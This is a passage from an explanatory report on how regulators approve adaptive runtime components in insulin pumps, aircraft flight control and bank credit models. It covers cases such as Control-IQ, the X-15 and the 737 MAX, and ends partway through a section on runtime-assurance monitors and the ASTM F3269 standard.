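# Regulating adaptive runtime components in medical, aviation and financial AI systems

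## What an adaptive runtime component is and what approval assumes

An adaptive runtime component is a part of a deployed system that changes the system's behaviour in response to the current input, context or history. Insulin pumps, aircraft, bank credit models and large language models can all contain one. These components are hard to regulate because approval ordinarily covers a finished product, and products that contain them are designed to behave differently from one hour to the next.

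Control-IQ, a program that the US company Tandem Diabetes Care sells for insulin pumps, is an example. Innolitics' *Control-IQ Technology* (2019), a consultancy's transcript of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decision memorandum, describes how it works. The program predicts the wearer's glucose 30 minutes ahead from past glucose sensor readings, the insulin already delivered and what the wearer has entered about food, exercise and sleep. It can then raise, lower or suspend the background flow of insulin every five minutes, or up to 288 times a day, without FDA reviewing any of these adjustments. It can also add a correction dose when it predicts that glucose will go too high.

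In December 2019, FDA authorized the rule that Control-IQ uses to produce doses, together with conditions on its use. The rule aims for a glucose level of 112.5 to 160 mg/dL in normal use, 112.5 to 120 in sleep mode and 140 to 160 during exercise. Wearers can switch modes but cannot edit the ranges. The authorization covered people aged 14 and over with type 1 diabetes and a prescription, using one of two named insulins at a single concentration, with a compatible sensor and pump. The label warned against use by anyone who weighed under 55 pounds or needed less than 10 units of insulin a day, because the program could not operate safely below those values. FDA had previously approved dosing software only as part of a single, predefined system. Control-IQ was the first dosing controller it authorized for use with other interoperable devices, according to Healio's *FDA authorizes marketing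 of first interoperable insulin dosing controller* (2019).

Two later filings show that the authorization is tied to the insulins and patients named on the label. In 2025 Tandem had to make a new submission, backed by a clinical study, to add one more insulin, Lyumjev, as Innolitics' *Control-IQ+ technology* (2025) records. In 2026 it filed another to add pregnant women with type 1 diabetes. FDA's comparison of the new product with its predecessor, in Innolitics' *Control-IQ+ technology* (2026), lists the population as the only difference, and the target ranges were still those of 2019. Going by the dates in FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) and *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), the reviews took 68 and 73 days.

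The insulin dose may change every five minutes without any filing because FDA has examined the rule that produces the changes. Adding a new brand of insulin to the label takes a submission and a couple of months. The new insulin may act on the body differently, and the rule's record with the old ones does not show how well it will work with the new one.

### One formula and four cases

A single formula covers the pump and the other systems:

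y = f(x; c(x, h))

Here x is the current input, h is the stored history, c is the adaptive runtime component, and f is the part it acts on. In an AI system, f is the base model, which is the trained model whose behaviour the component alters, and in the pump it is the delivery mechanism. The component reads x and h and produces a setting, c(x, h), and f turns x into the output y under that setting. For Control-IQ, x is the latest glucose reading and the wearer's entries, h is the record of earlier readings and doses, c(x, h) is the commanded rate, and y is the insulin that flows. A component that reads the system's input or state and sets how another part acts, as this one does, is a controller.

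The word "adaptive" runs together four situations that the formula keeps apart.

**A fixed component without memory.** If c never changes and keeps no history, h drops out, and f(x; c(x)) is one fixed function of x, however complex it is. Many aircraft, for example, have flight-control software that uses a table to look up how far to move a control surface for a given pull on the stick at the current airspeed and altitude. The same deflection has more effect at high speed, so the software moves the surface less. Engineers call this gain scheduling. The software responds differently at 150 knots than at 450, but the table doesn't change, so a test result at one speed and altitude still holds the next time the aircraft is there.

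**A fixed component with memory.** Control-IQ is an example. A reading of 150 mg/dL an hour after a large insulin dose calls for a different delivery rate from the same reading after a night without one. Because the program counts delivered insulin in its prediction, it can respond differently to the two even though its rule hasn't changed. Testers therefore have to cover sequences of inputs. For example, if a sensor had 100 distinguishable readings and only the last six mattered (half an hour's worth), there would be 100⁶, or a trillion, possible histories, without counting doses or meals.

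In continuous learning, software automatically changes a deployed model's parameters using new data. For example, a bank might score loan applicants with a model that has a component for converting scores into probabilities of default. Every month, the component re-estimates that conversion using loans that have since defaulted or been repaid. An applicant whose file hasn't changed might be given a 4% probability of default in March and 6% in June, without anyone at the bank having decided on the change. FDA uses the terms "continual machine learning" and "unlocked" for such a model. In its *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for an advisory committee, FDA wrote that it had not yet authorized any unlocked AI-enabled device.

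**People may replace a component or its base model.** A firm might build a clinical documentation tool on another company's language model and add a steering component, which changes the model's behaviour at runtime by altering its internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) but not its weights. If the supplier then swaps in a newer model, the steering component will be unchanged but fitted to the old model's internals. FDA's briefing raised this general problem. A device maker may have very limited control over someone else's foundation model, and a change in that model can affect the device's intended use or bias its performance.

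Between replacements, a steered language model falls under one of the first three headings, depending on its gate, which sets whether and how strongly to steer for each input. The model resembles the flight-control table if the gate is fixed and uses only the current text, and the pump if the gate retains information from earlier sessions.

The border between remembering and learning is softer than the four headings suggest. Write θₜ for a learning component's parameters at time t, and let a fixed update rule U produce the next ones from new data d:

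θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, dₜ)

The parameters θₜ can be treated as history. The component is then c(x, h) with h = θₜ, and neither c nor U ever changes. A maker who wanted to avoid the word "learning" could therefore describe any system that learns by a fixed rule as a fixed system with a memory. The practical difference is in what h can hold. In the pump, h holds glucose readings and insulin doses, which have known physical ranges that a tester can sample. In the credit model, h holds parameters, and every setting of those parameters amounts to another model, so a regulator can accept the pump's kind of memory without accepting this kind.

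Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, sorted 48 ways of modifying a trained model and found a similarly blurred boundary: ordinary retraining gradually becomes continual learning as the updates get smaller and more constrained. One of their six dimensions is persistence, or how long a modification lasts, which ranges from changes that vanish with the session to changes that accumulate without bound. Regulators may find it more useful to ask how long a system's changes last than whether it "learns".

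The usual definition of a fixed model has the same gap. Regulators also call such models "locked" or "frozen", and FDA's digital health glossary, which is educational and not binding, defines a locked model as one that gives the same output each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. As the memorandum describes it, Control-IQ does not change with use, but it gives the same output for the same input only if "input" means the whole record and not just the latest reading. Generative models can also give different outputs for the same input because, as FDA noted in its 2024 briefing, their makers can intend the outputs to vary. In that case, the probability of each output stays fixed. From here on, this report uses "fixed model" in a narrower, more useful sense, to mean a model whose parameters do not change after approval, though its outputs vary with its inputs.

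### How the three regimes work

Most medical devices need authorization before sale, and the requirements increase with risk. US law sorts devices into three classes. The lowest-risk devices generally go on sale without review. For a device of low to moderate risk that resembles one already on the market, the maker files a 510(k) notification showing that the two are "substantially equivalent". High-risk devices go through premarket approval, the most demanding route. A new type of device automatically starts in the highest class, whatever its risk, but FDA can move it to a lower one through the De Novo procedure. Control-IQ took that route. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) placed its type in class II, the middle class, and set the "special controls" that every later product of the type must meet. The controller may take glucose readings only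 from cleared sensors and may command only cleared pumps, unless FDA allows an alternative. It must keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds, and it must store a record of its commands and malfunctions. The maker must also show that it has controlled every hazard and has validated all the controls "in the final device design". The whole procedure assumes, as that phrase does, that there is a final design. The EU, the United Kingdom and Canada also require authorization before sale for all but the lowest-risk devices, though in the EU private organisations called notified bodies do most of the assessing.

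Aviation authorities certify a type design, meaning the drawings, specifications and software that define an aircraft model, and every aircraft built must conform to it. The applicant identifies how each system can fail and grades each failure by its effect, from none to catastrophic. For large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, which by convention means a probability of less than about one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can measure a failure rate that low for software, so the authorities look at how the developer wrote and checked it. The industry standard, DO-178C, has five levels of scrutiny, ranging from level E, which requires almost nothing because a failure would not affect safety, to level A, for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Level A requires the most checks and the most independence between the people who write the code and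 the people who verify it. Later changes to the type design also need approval. The process assumes that engineers can specify what the software will do before the aircraft flies.

Banks, by contrast, can decide to use most models without an authority's prior approval. The main exceptions are the models that large banks use to calculate their own capital requirements. Supervisors later examine whether the bank has its model risk under control, meaning the risk of loss or harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. They expect the bank to keep an inventory of its models, have people independent of the developers challenge each important one, and compare predictions with results for as long as a model is in service. A bank that does this badly faces criticism from its examiners and, in serious cases, formal orders. US supervisors set out this approach in 2011, and British and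 Canadian supervisors have published their own versions. A model that recalibrates itself doesn't breach a certificate, since none describes a fixed version of it, but it does make the bank's own checking harder because the model that independent reviewers signed off in January may have different parameters by June.

### Intended use, verification, validation and drift

Four concepts recur in all three settings under different names. One is intended use, which is the purpose, users and conditions for which a product is approved. For Control-IQ, it includes the age limits, named insulins and compatible sensors. Under US law, intended use depends on the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling, and FDA can infer that intent from the product's design as well as from the maker's statements. The boundary is easy to find for a pump but may not be for a generative model.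 FDA's 2024 briefing describes a tool meant to summarize a conversation between patient and clinician. If the tool invents content, the summary may include a diagnosis that nobody raised, which would take the product outside its intended use even though nobody had altered it.

Verification checks that a product meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. When a pump loses contact with its sensor, for example, a verification test establishes whether the software responds and logs the event as specified. Validation establishes whether people with diabetes can use the pump safely at home, and FDA's special controls call for clinical data and a human factors study to show this. Software can pass verification and still fail validation if its specification is bad. Confusingly, machine-learning engineers also use "validation" for the stage at which they compare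 candidate models during development. FDA's glossary calls that stage tuning, because "validation" already has a regulatory meaning.

Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to the right outputs, that can degrade performance. FDA's glossary defines only the first kind, which it calls data drift. Afdideh and colleagues cover both and explain why the difference matters. If a lender starts to attract younger applicants, the inputs have changed, and software can often detect this from the applications alone. If a recession makes people with the same income and history more likely to default, the inputs now relate differently to the right outputs. Detecting and repairing this second kind of drift usually takes labelled outcomes, which for loans arrive months or years late.

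Freezing a model does not keep its performance constant, mainly because of drift. Even if f and c stay as the regulator saw them, the distribution of x or the right y for a given x can change. A maker who freezes the product keeps the function that was tested, but its performance may get worse. Letting the product adapt may keep it accurate, but the product in use is then no longer the one that was tested.

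### Five views and three questions

Regulators and engineers have answered that dilemma in five ways. Aviation authorities fix the design and want its behaviour specified and verified before flight. Engineers who work on runtime assurance would contain the component, letting it vary or even learn as long as a verified monitor switches to a safe fallback before the system crosses a limit. Medical regulators have begun to approve changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) invites the maker of an AI-enabled device to submit, with the device, a plan describing the intended modifications, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely impact. Once FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can carry out those modifications without further submissions. Bank supervisors mostly rely on monitoring during use. A fifth approach,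 raised for generative medical devices, is to test the whole deployed system, somewhat as medical boards test doctors, and to monitor it afterwards.

Few people hold only one of these views, and Control-IQ's paperwork combines several of them. FDA examined a fixed rule, limited which devices the controller may connect to, and reserved the power to require data collection after sale. In 2025 it also authorized a change plan, but the plan covers only edits to the user guides when a compatible pump gains clearance, not changes to the algorithm. People disagree about which of these safeguards regulators should rely on most when a component does more than a pump controller.

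It depends on three questions. The first is what counts as a change to a product. If the dose can change 288 times a day without counting as a change to the product, it is unclear how much longer the memory, or how much wider the range of behaviour, would have to become before the product counted as changed. The second is whether testing before release can establish how a component behaves in untested contexts. The third is whether methods developed for pumps, aircraft and credit models also work for steered language models, where x can be any text and c acts on internal activations that engineers only partly understand.

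## How aviation approves a design that is fixed before flight

Aviation authorities take the strictest of the five views. An aircraft's software may respond differently to every gust, but it must follow the rule that the authority approved with the type design.

The best argument for fixing a design before flight is that it lets authorities combine evidence from different sources. Even if nothing failed, it would take three billion flight hours to show with 95% confidence that an aircraft meets the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 200 years. Authorities therefore rely on a combination of reviews, analyses, laboratory tests, flight tests and service history, which they can combine only if it all concerns the same design. If each of the 5,000 aircraft kept learning separately, the fleet would soon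 contain 5,000 designs, and a safe year for one would be weak evidence that another was safe.

A fixed design also helps the people who work with it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stresses in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that pilots need a solid understanding of how automation operates and malfunctions. That understanding would be hard to maintain if the automation changed between flights. After an accident, investigators can reproduce a fault in an identical copy, and one correction fixes the whole fleet. A fixed design also has a designer who is responsible for it, which the FAA says the regulatory system relies on.

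### Requirements, code and tests

Under each of these arguments, the aircraft's behavior may vary, as long as somebody has specified and checked how. Developers usually show this for software by following DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in December 2011. They first take the software's level, from A to E, from the aircraft's safety assessment. Level A has 71 objectives, 30 of which need an independent check, and Level D has 26 objectives.

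Engineers then turn the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, which set out what the software must do, and turn those into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code from directly. They keep links between requirements, code and tests, so that a reviewer can trace any requirement to its code and tests, or any piece of code to the requirement it serves. If code serves no requirement, the developer has to remove it, justify it or write the missing requirement. Testers derive their tests from the requirements and include both normal and abnormal inputs.

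Structural coverage analysis then measures how much of the code those tests exercised. Suppose the software should push the nose down when the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the nose is too high.

| Level | What the tests must exercise | Tests needed for this rule |
|---|---|---|
| C | Every statement | 1: all three conditions true |
| B | Every decision, with both outcomes | 2: one where the software acts and one where it does not |
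| A | Every condition, shown to change the outcome on its own | 4: all true, then each condition false in turn |

Testing every combination would take eight tests. With ten conditions joined in the same way, the level A criterion would require 11 tests, while testing every combination would require 1,024. A gap in coverage can reveal a missing test, a missing requirement or code that no requirement covers. But coverage can't reveal a wrong requirement, because the tests are based on the requirements.

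Much aircraft software also reads tables and configuration files. DO-178C calls these parameter data items: data that influence what the software does without altering its executable code, and that the developer manages separately from that code. Such a file gets the same level as the software that reads it. The developer normally verifies the two together, but may verify the file separately if four conditions hold:

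- tests have shown that the software correctly handles every file with the permitted structure and attributes;
- the software copes safely with files that break those rules;
- the developer can verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents;
- the project's records allow separate management of the file.

DO-178C allows a maker to present a learning system as a fixed one with a memory, but the maker must then meet these conditions. Engineers follow the standard if they revise a table on the ground, verify it and load it under an approved change. If software rewrites its own table in flight, the aircraft relies on values that nobody has verified. A neural network's weights are also a file of numbers read by fixed code, but the third condition is hard to meet for them. A developer can check that the file is complete and uncorrupted, but cannot work out from the numbers everything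 the network will do.

### Why a gain-scheduled autopilot passes

The flight-control table in the previous section meets that condition, and a simplified autopilot shows why. It controls how fast an aircraft rolls:

dp/dt = b·q·K·(r − p)

Here p is the actual roll rate and r is the autopilot's target rate. K is the gain, which sets how far the software moves the ailerons for a given error. The constant b describes the airframe, and q is the dynamic pressure of the oncoming air, which grows with the square of airspeed. The product bqK sets how quickly the aircraft responds. If the sensors, computers and actuators have a total delay of τ, this loop is stable only while bqKτ is below π/2, or about 1.57.

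Suppose engineers choose K so that bqK is 2 per second at 150 knots, and the delay τ is 0.1 seconds. Then bqKτ is 0.2, well inside the limit. At 450 knots, three times the speed, q is nine times as high. With the same gain, bqKτ would be 1.8, and the aircraft would roll from side to side in growing swings. Gain scheduling prevents this by making K inversely proportional to q, so at 450 knots the software uses a ninth of the gain and bqKτ is 0.2 again.

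The gain changes throughout the flight according to a fixed rule based on airspeed, so engineers can calculate the stability margin at any speed. They can also calculate how much error in the measured airspeed the loop can tolerate. If the true airspeed is 10% above the measured one, the product rises only to 0.24. The loop becomes unstable only when the true airspeed reaches 2.8 times the measured one. A real aircraft needs a more detailed model and wider margins, but the method is the same.

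Jeff Shamma and Michael Athans pointed out in *Gain Scheduling: Potential Hazards and Possible Remedies* (1992) that engineers usually analyse each point in the table as if the aircraft stayed there, so the result may not hold if conditions change quickly compared with the aircraft's own motion. Developers therefore test the transitions too, in simulation and in flight, which is feasible because the table has few inputs. Twenty speeds and twenty altitudes make 400 points, with smooth behaviour in between. A camera image with a million pixels has no comparable grid, so this approach is hard to apply to machine learning systems with such inputs.

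### Learned models and learning models

The FAA mainly distinguishes between fixed models, which it calls "learned AI", and continuous learning, which it calls "learning AI". It first officially released the roadmap that makes this distinction in August 2024, according to its timeline (FAA, 2024).

Learned AI, which is fixed before flight, can go through assurance during design, as other software does. The maker may collect data in service and use them to train a better version, but each new version needs its own safety assurance, and FAA accepts that this limits how often makers can update. FAA cites the newest aircraft collision-avoidance systems as a case in which machine learning has already entered aviation standards. These systems use risk models developed with machine learning, while older ones used logic that engineers built from scenarios. Nobody could qualify every version of learning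 AI, which keeps changing in service, so the assurance would have to cover the learning itself, which FAA treats as a research topic. FAA warns that such a system may learn something inaccurate and become less safe, and suggests that new regulations may be needed, for example to require active monitoring or recurrent certification.

Freezing a model doesn't make it fit DO-178C. A designer can write a requirement that a network should recognize runways, but cannot break it down into lower-level requirements that would explain thousands of weights. The FAA expects its general airworthiness regulations to be adequate for learned AI but considers the existing software guidance inadequate. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes the same gap, with the training process and weights taking the place of source code and no low-level design connecting them to the requirements.

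Developers of a frozen image classifier lack a reason, traceable to a requirement, to expect the right answer on an image that nobody tested. Discussions of this problem often loosely blame unpredictability. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a paper from the University of the Witwatersrand, contrasts standards that assume deterministic behaviour with AI that is "adaptive and non-deterministic". But a frozen classifier does not adapt, and it can give the same answer to the same image every time.

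The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a substitute called learning assurance. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Concept Paper Issue 02, March 2024) asks for evidence about the training data, the learning process and its verification. Developers have to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning, and that the model performs adequately on unseen data and stays robust in foreseeable conditions. The guidance covers models trained offline and frozen at approval, and excludes models that adapt in operation.

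EASA restricts even frozen machine-learning models. For models trained on labelled examples (supervised learning), it will at first accept no component at the two most critical software levels, A and B. For models trained on unlabelled data (unsupervised learning), it will accept only level D. EASA set these limits because it does not yet have methods of compliance for some of the hardest objectives. A gain table can therefore control an airliner at level A, but a frozen neural network currently cannot. Approval in aviation requires a design that is fixed and that engineers can analyse.

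EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published in November 2025, is the first step in turning this guidance into rules. It responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, make Issue 02 its basis. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* lists the planned extensions as reinforcement learning, knowledge-based technologies, and hybrid and generative systems. Learning in service isn't on that list. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, doesn't require it, because a developer can train a system in a simulator and then freeze it. Aviation is therefore starting from a narrower position than the AI Act, which contemplates high-risk systems that keep learning after sale and,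 in Article 15, requires developers to limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

The rules and the industry standard behind them are both unfinished. NPA 2025-07 contains only a generic framework, and a second proposal is supposed to add it to the regulations for aircraft design, maintenance, air traffic management and other domains. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA would issue the second proposal in 2026. EASA (2026) listed its recent AI work in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, but the list does not include a second proposal. The latest document listed is a draft Issue 03 of the concept paper, on which EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent.

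Two bodies are writing the standard together. The engineering society SAE calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, calls it ED-324. A draft went out for consultation on 1 August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The president's message in EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists it among the standards under development. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* gives December 2026 as the target, and *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, still described the standard as in development in November. For now, applicants work out their evidence with the authorities project by project, through issue papers at the FAA and certification review items at EASA.

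### The X-15 flight of November 1967

Engineers who distrust adaptive flight control often cite the loss of the third X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space. Air density changes enormously on such a flight, so the aircraft carried the MH-96, a Honeywell system that adjusted its own gains. It raised the gain on each axis until the controls began a small, rapid oscillation, then held the gain near that point. The system thus kept bqK in the roll equation close to the stability limit without measuring q. The gain rose in thin air. As the aircraft descended into thicker air, the oscillation grew and the system lowered the gain.

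On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams took the aircraft to 266,000 feet on its 65th free flight. During the climb, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment degraded the control system. Adams then let the aircraft drift off its heading, which NASA's accident report of January 1968 attributed to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo. The instrument could show either roll or sideslip, and Adams apparently mistook a roll reading for sideslip and steered further off heading. The aircraft turned sideways to its direction of flight and began to spin at about 230,000 feet and five times the speed of sound.

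The aircraft came out of the spin at about 118,000 feet, upside down and diving at Mach 4.7. The MH-96 contributed to the accident from this point. It went into a sustained oscillation in pitch and did not reduce the gain as the air thickened. By about 65,000 feet, where the speed was Mach 3.9, dynamic pressure would have risen roughly eightfold in a standard atmosphere, so the gain needed to fall by about the same factor. The pitching grew more violent until the loads passed 15 g and the aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

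The adaptive system did not cause the loss of control, but it probably removed any remaining chance of recovery. The investigators mainly recommended giving the control room a heading display and screening pilots for susceptibility to vertigo.

The accident is less direct evidence for fixing designs than its reputation suggests. The MH-96 was a fixed component with memory, like the insulin pump. Nobody had changed its rule, and it did not learn the way a retrained model does. Its memory held little more than a gain for each axis. Unlike the gains in a gain table, these depended on how the aircraft had recently been oscillating, so engineers couldn't list the gain for each speed and altitude and check the list. They would have had to analyse sequences of events, including a recovery from a hypersonic spin that nobody had planned for. The accident therefore supports requiring that behaviour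 depend on quantities whose full range engineers can check.

Zachary Dydek, Anuradha Annaswamy and Eugene Lavretsky simulated the flight in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010). A newer adaptive controller, whose design rests on a mathematical stability argument, kept control in simulated conditions where their model of the MH-96 lost it. This suggests that the weakness lay in the MH-96's rule for changing the gain rather than in adaptive control in general, though a simulation made four decades later can't settle what would have happened. The crash also doesn't show that a fixed-gain aircraft would have survived.

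### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX accidents are a harder case for defenders of fixed designs, because the software central to them was fixed, approved and identical across the fleet. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. If the pilot used the electric trim switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS stopped, waited five seconds and acted again if the reading was still high.

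The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. According to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain trimmed it back up more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. The day before, another crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the electric trim, with the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. On 10 March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

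MCAS had become much more powerful during development. Boeing first intended it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the load factor were high (well over 1 g), and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where a given stabilizer movement has less effect. Boeing removed the load-factor condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, with smaller movements at higher speeds. Using larger movements at low speed was a kind of gain scheduling, and it was sensible if the angle-of-attack reading was right.

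Boeing did not fully update its safety assessment to reflect the change. It had classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and it kept that rating after the change. The Indonesian investigators pointed out that a "major" rating did not require the detailed failure analyses that a higher rating would have. If Boeing had rated the failure catastrophic, US rules would have forbidden a design in which a single fault could cause it, so MCAS could not have depended on one sensor. Boeing based its rating on the assumption that pilots would recognize the problem and respond quickly. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of that assumption had not included a false angle reading and all the other cockpit alarms it sets off.

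FAA also had incomplete information. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA's flight-test staff knew about the 2016 change but key certification engineers did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from ten aviation authorities, found that the certification documents submitted to FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function.

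DO-178C alone could not have caught the error in MCAS, which lay in the system's requirement and its hazard rating. MCAS's trigger resembles the three-condition rule in the table. It could have passed all four level A tests because it was required to act on the reading of one sensor, and it did. Fixing a design also preserves its mistakes, so every aircraft that Boeing delivered with MCAS had the same error.

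Still, the case gives little support to designs that change in service. A learning controller that relied on the same sensor would have received the same false reading. Boeing made the harmful change before approval, when it expanded the function faster than it updated the analysis, which broke the principle aviation claims to follow. A single design also made the remedy simpler. Authorities grounded the whole fleet, and in November 2020 the FAA ordered a single software revision for it. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by too much. It acts only once each time the angle rises, and it can't move the stabilizer further than a pilot can counteract by pulling back on the control column.

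### Drift and damage

One objection to a fixed design is that it cannot respond when operating conditions change or the aircraft breaks. Changing conditions are a small problem for conventional flight control, because the physics of air stays the same and a gain table can remain valid for decades. Learned models are more vulnerable. For example, a network trained to recognize runways may do worse after airports install different lights. The FAA's approach is to keep the model fixed in service. If operating conditions depart from those considered at approval, the case goes to the in-service safety programme that also handles problems with other equipment. The maker can then retrain the model and have the new version assured.

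That approach works well if operating conditions change slowly and somebody notices when they do. Airport lighting probably changes slowly enough, but it is less certain that somebody would notice. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* describes practical guidance for the operational phase as vague, or dependent on processes led by developers and operators.

When an aircraft is damaged in flight, there is no time to approve a new version of its design. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst over Iowa and disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the flight controls stopped working. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the other two engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing at Sioux City. The aircraft had no automatic procedure for this, but a fixed design could have included one. NASA engineers later wrote software that steers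 by engine thrust alone, and in August 1995 a test pilot used it to land an MD-11, the DC-10's successor. Airbus aircraft likewise switch to simpler control rules, verified in advance, when sensors or computers fail.

The reply works only for damage that engineers have foreseen. For other damage, airlines rely on pilots to improvise, as the DC-10's crew did. The objection is therefore stronger for the aircraft in EASA's draft Issue 03, which may have no human on board or watching. Unforeseen damage is also the main reason researchers have flown experimental controllers that adapt in flight, with a monitor that can switch to a fixed controller.

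## Letting a component adapt within limits enforced by a verified monitor

Engineers who fly these experimental controllers rely on runtime assurance. They verify the monitor and the fallback rather than trying to prove that the adaptive part will always behave well.

Neural networks can't satisfy DO-178C because nobody can trace thousands of weights to requirements. A limit on what the aircraft may do is much easier to specify. "Stay 100 metres above the ground" means the same thing whether a pilot, a gain table or a neural network is flying. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that when a monitor enforces the limits, verifying safety gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the work when they change the controller. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), from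 the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, accepts that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, provided the architecture stops this from affecting safety.

This approach also implies that altering the limit, the monitor or the fallback changes the certified product, while retraining the adaptive part or letting it learn in flight mostly does not.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* traces to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. It has a complex controller, a simple controller and some decision logic. The complex controller runs the system nearly all the time, and *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) notes that it may be adaptive and need not offer any guarantees. The simple controller may perform worse, but engineers can verify that it keeps the system safe. The decision logic chooses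 between them, in a cycle that repeats many times a second:

1. The complex controller reads the current state x and the history h, and proposes a command c(x, h).
2. The decision logic predicts the state F(x, c(x, h)) that this command would lead to.
3. If the predicted state lies in the safe set S, the command goes through.
4. If it does not, the simple controller's command b(x) goes through instead.

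The command u that reaches the aircraft is therefore:

u = c(x, h) if F(x, c(x, h)) is in S, and b(x) otherwise

Engineers choose S so that the simple controller, starting anywhere in S, keeps the system in S. If the system is in S now, either the proposed command keeps it there or the simple controller does, so it is in S at the next step and every step after that. This proof of safety does not depend on c, so the complex controller could be a neural network, a learning system or a random number generator. The system would stay in S as long as the sensors report x correctly, the prediction F is accurate, and the decision logic and the simple controller run on time.

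Designers must also decide when to return control to the adaptive component. An unlatched system returns it as soon as the danger has passed, which can cause rapid switching back and forth. A latched system waits for a separate condition, such as a clear flight path or a person's approval.

### When the monitor must act

The safe set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no brakes can stop it in time. The monitor must act while the fallback can still keep the system in the safe set.

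Suppose an aircraft must stay above a certain floor and is sinking at 20 m/s. The monitor takes 0.5 seconds to detect the danger and switch, and the recovery then accelerates the aircraft upward at 10 m/s². With sink rate v, delay τ and recovery acceleration a, the height lost is:

vτ + v²/2a = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 10) = 10 + 20 = 30 metres

The monitor must therefore trip at least 30 metres above the floor. At 25 metres the aircraft would still be above the floor, but it would be too late for this recovery. The required height is sensitive to each of the assumptions:

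| Change to the example | Height lost |
|---|---|
| None | 10 + 20 = 30 m |
| Detection takes 1 s | 20 + 20 = 40 m |
| Recovery gives only 8 m/s² | 10 + 25 = 35 m |
| Aircraft sinks at 40 m/s | 20 + 80 = 100 m |
| Controller accelerates the descent at 5 m/s² during the delay | 10.6 + 25.3 = about 36 m |

The last row follows from leaving the controller unverified. The designer has to allow for the worst command the aircraft can carry out, since nobody has shown what the controller will do in that half second.

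Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance, as they do with this formula, or have the monitor simulate the recovery during operation and check whether it would succeed. Calculating in advance leaves the monitor less to compute during operation, but it becomes intractable for systems with many variables. Simulation handles these systems better, but its predictions get less accurate the longer the recovery takes. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching logic the key challenge in a Simplex design and tests a cautious form of simulation on autonomous vehicles. The monitor computes every position the vehicle could reach and switches if any of them overlaps an obstacle or a position that another vehicle could reach.

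### The ASTM standard

ASTM, a US standards body, standardized this design as F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is still mainly for unmanned aircraft but may also apply to aircraft with pilots. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, whose affiliations include the FAA, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center, explain the reasoning behind the revision.

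The standard's term for the unverified part is the "complex function". It can be a machine-learning system, or a car component with a long service record but no aviation paperwork. Four verified components surround it:

- an input manager, which checks that incoming data are valid and consistent with each other;
- a safety monitor, which watches the complex function, the aircraft or both;
- a recovery function, which is the fallback;
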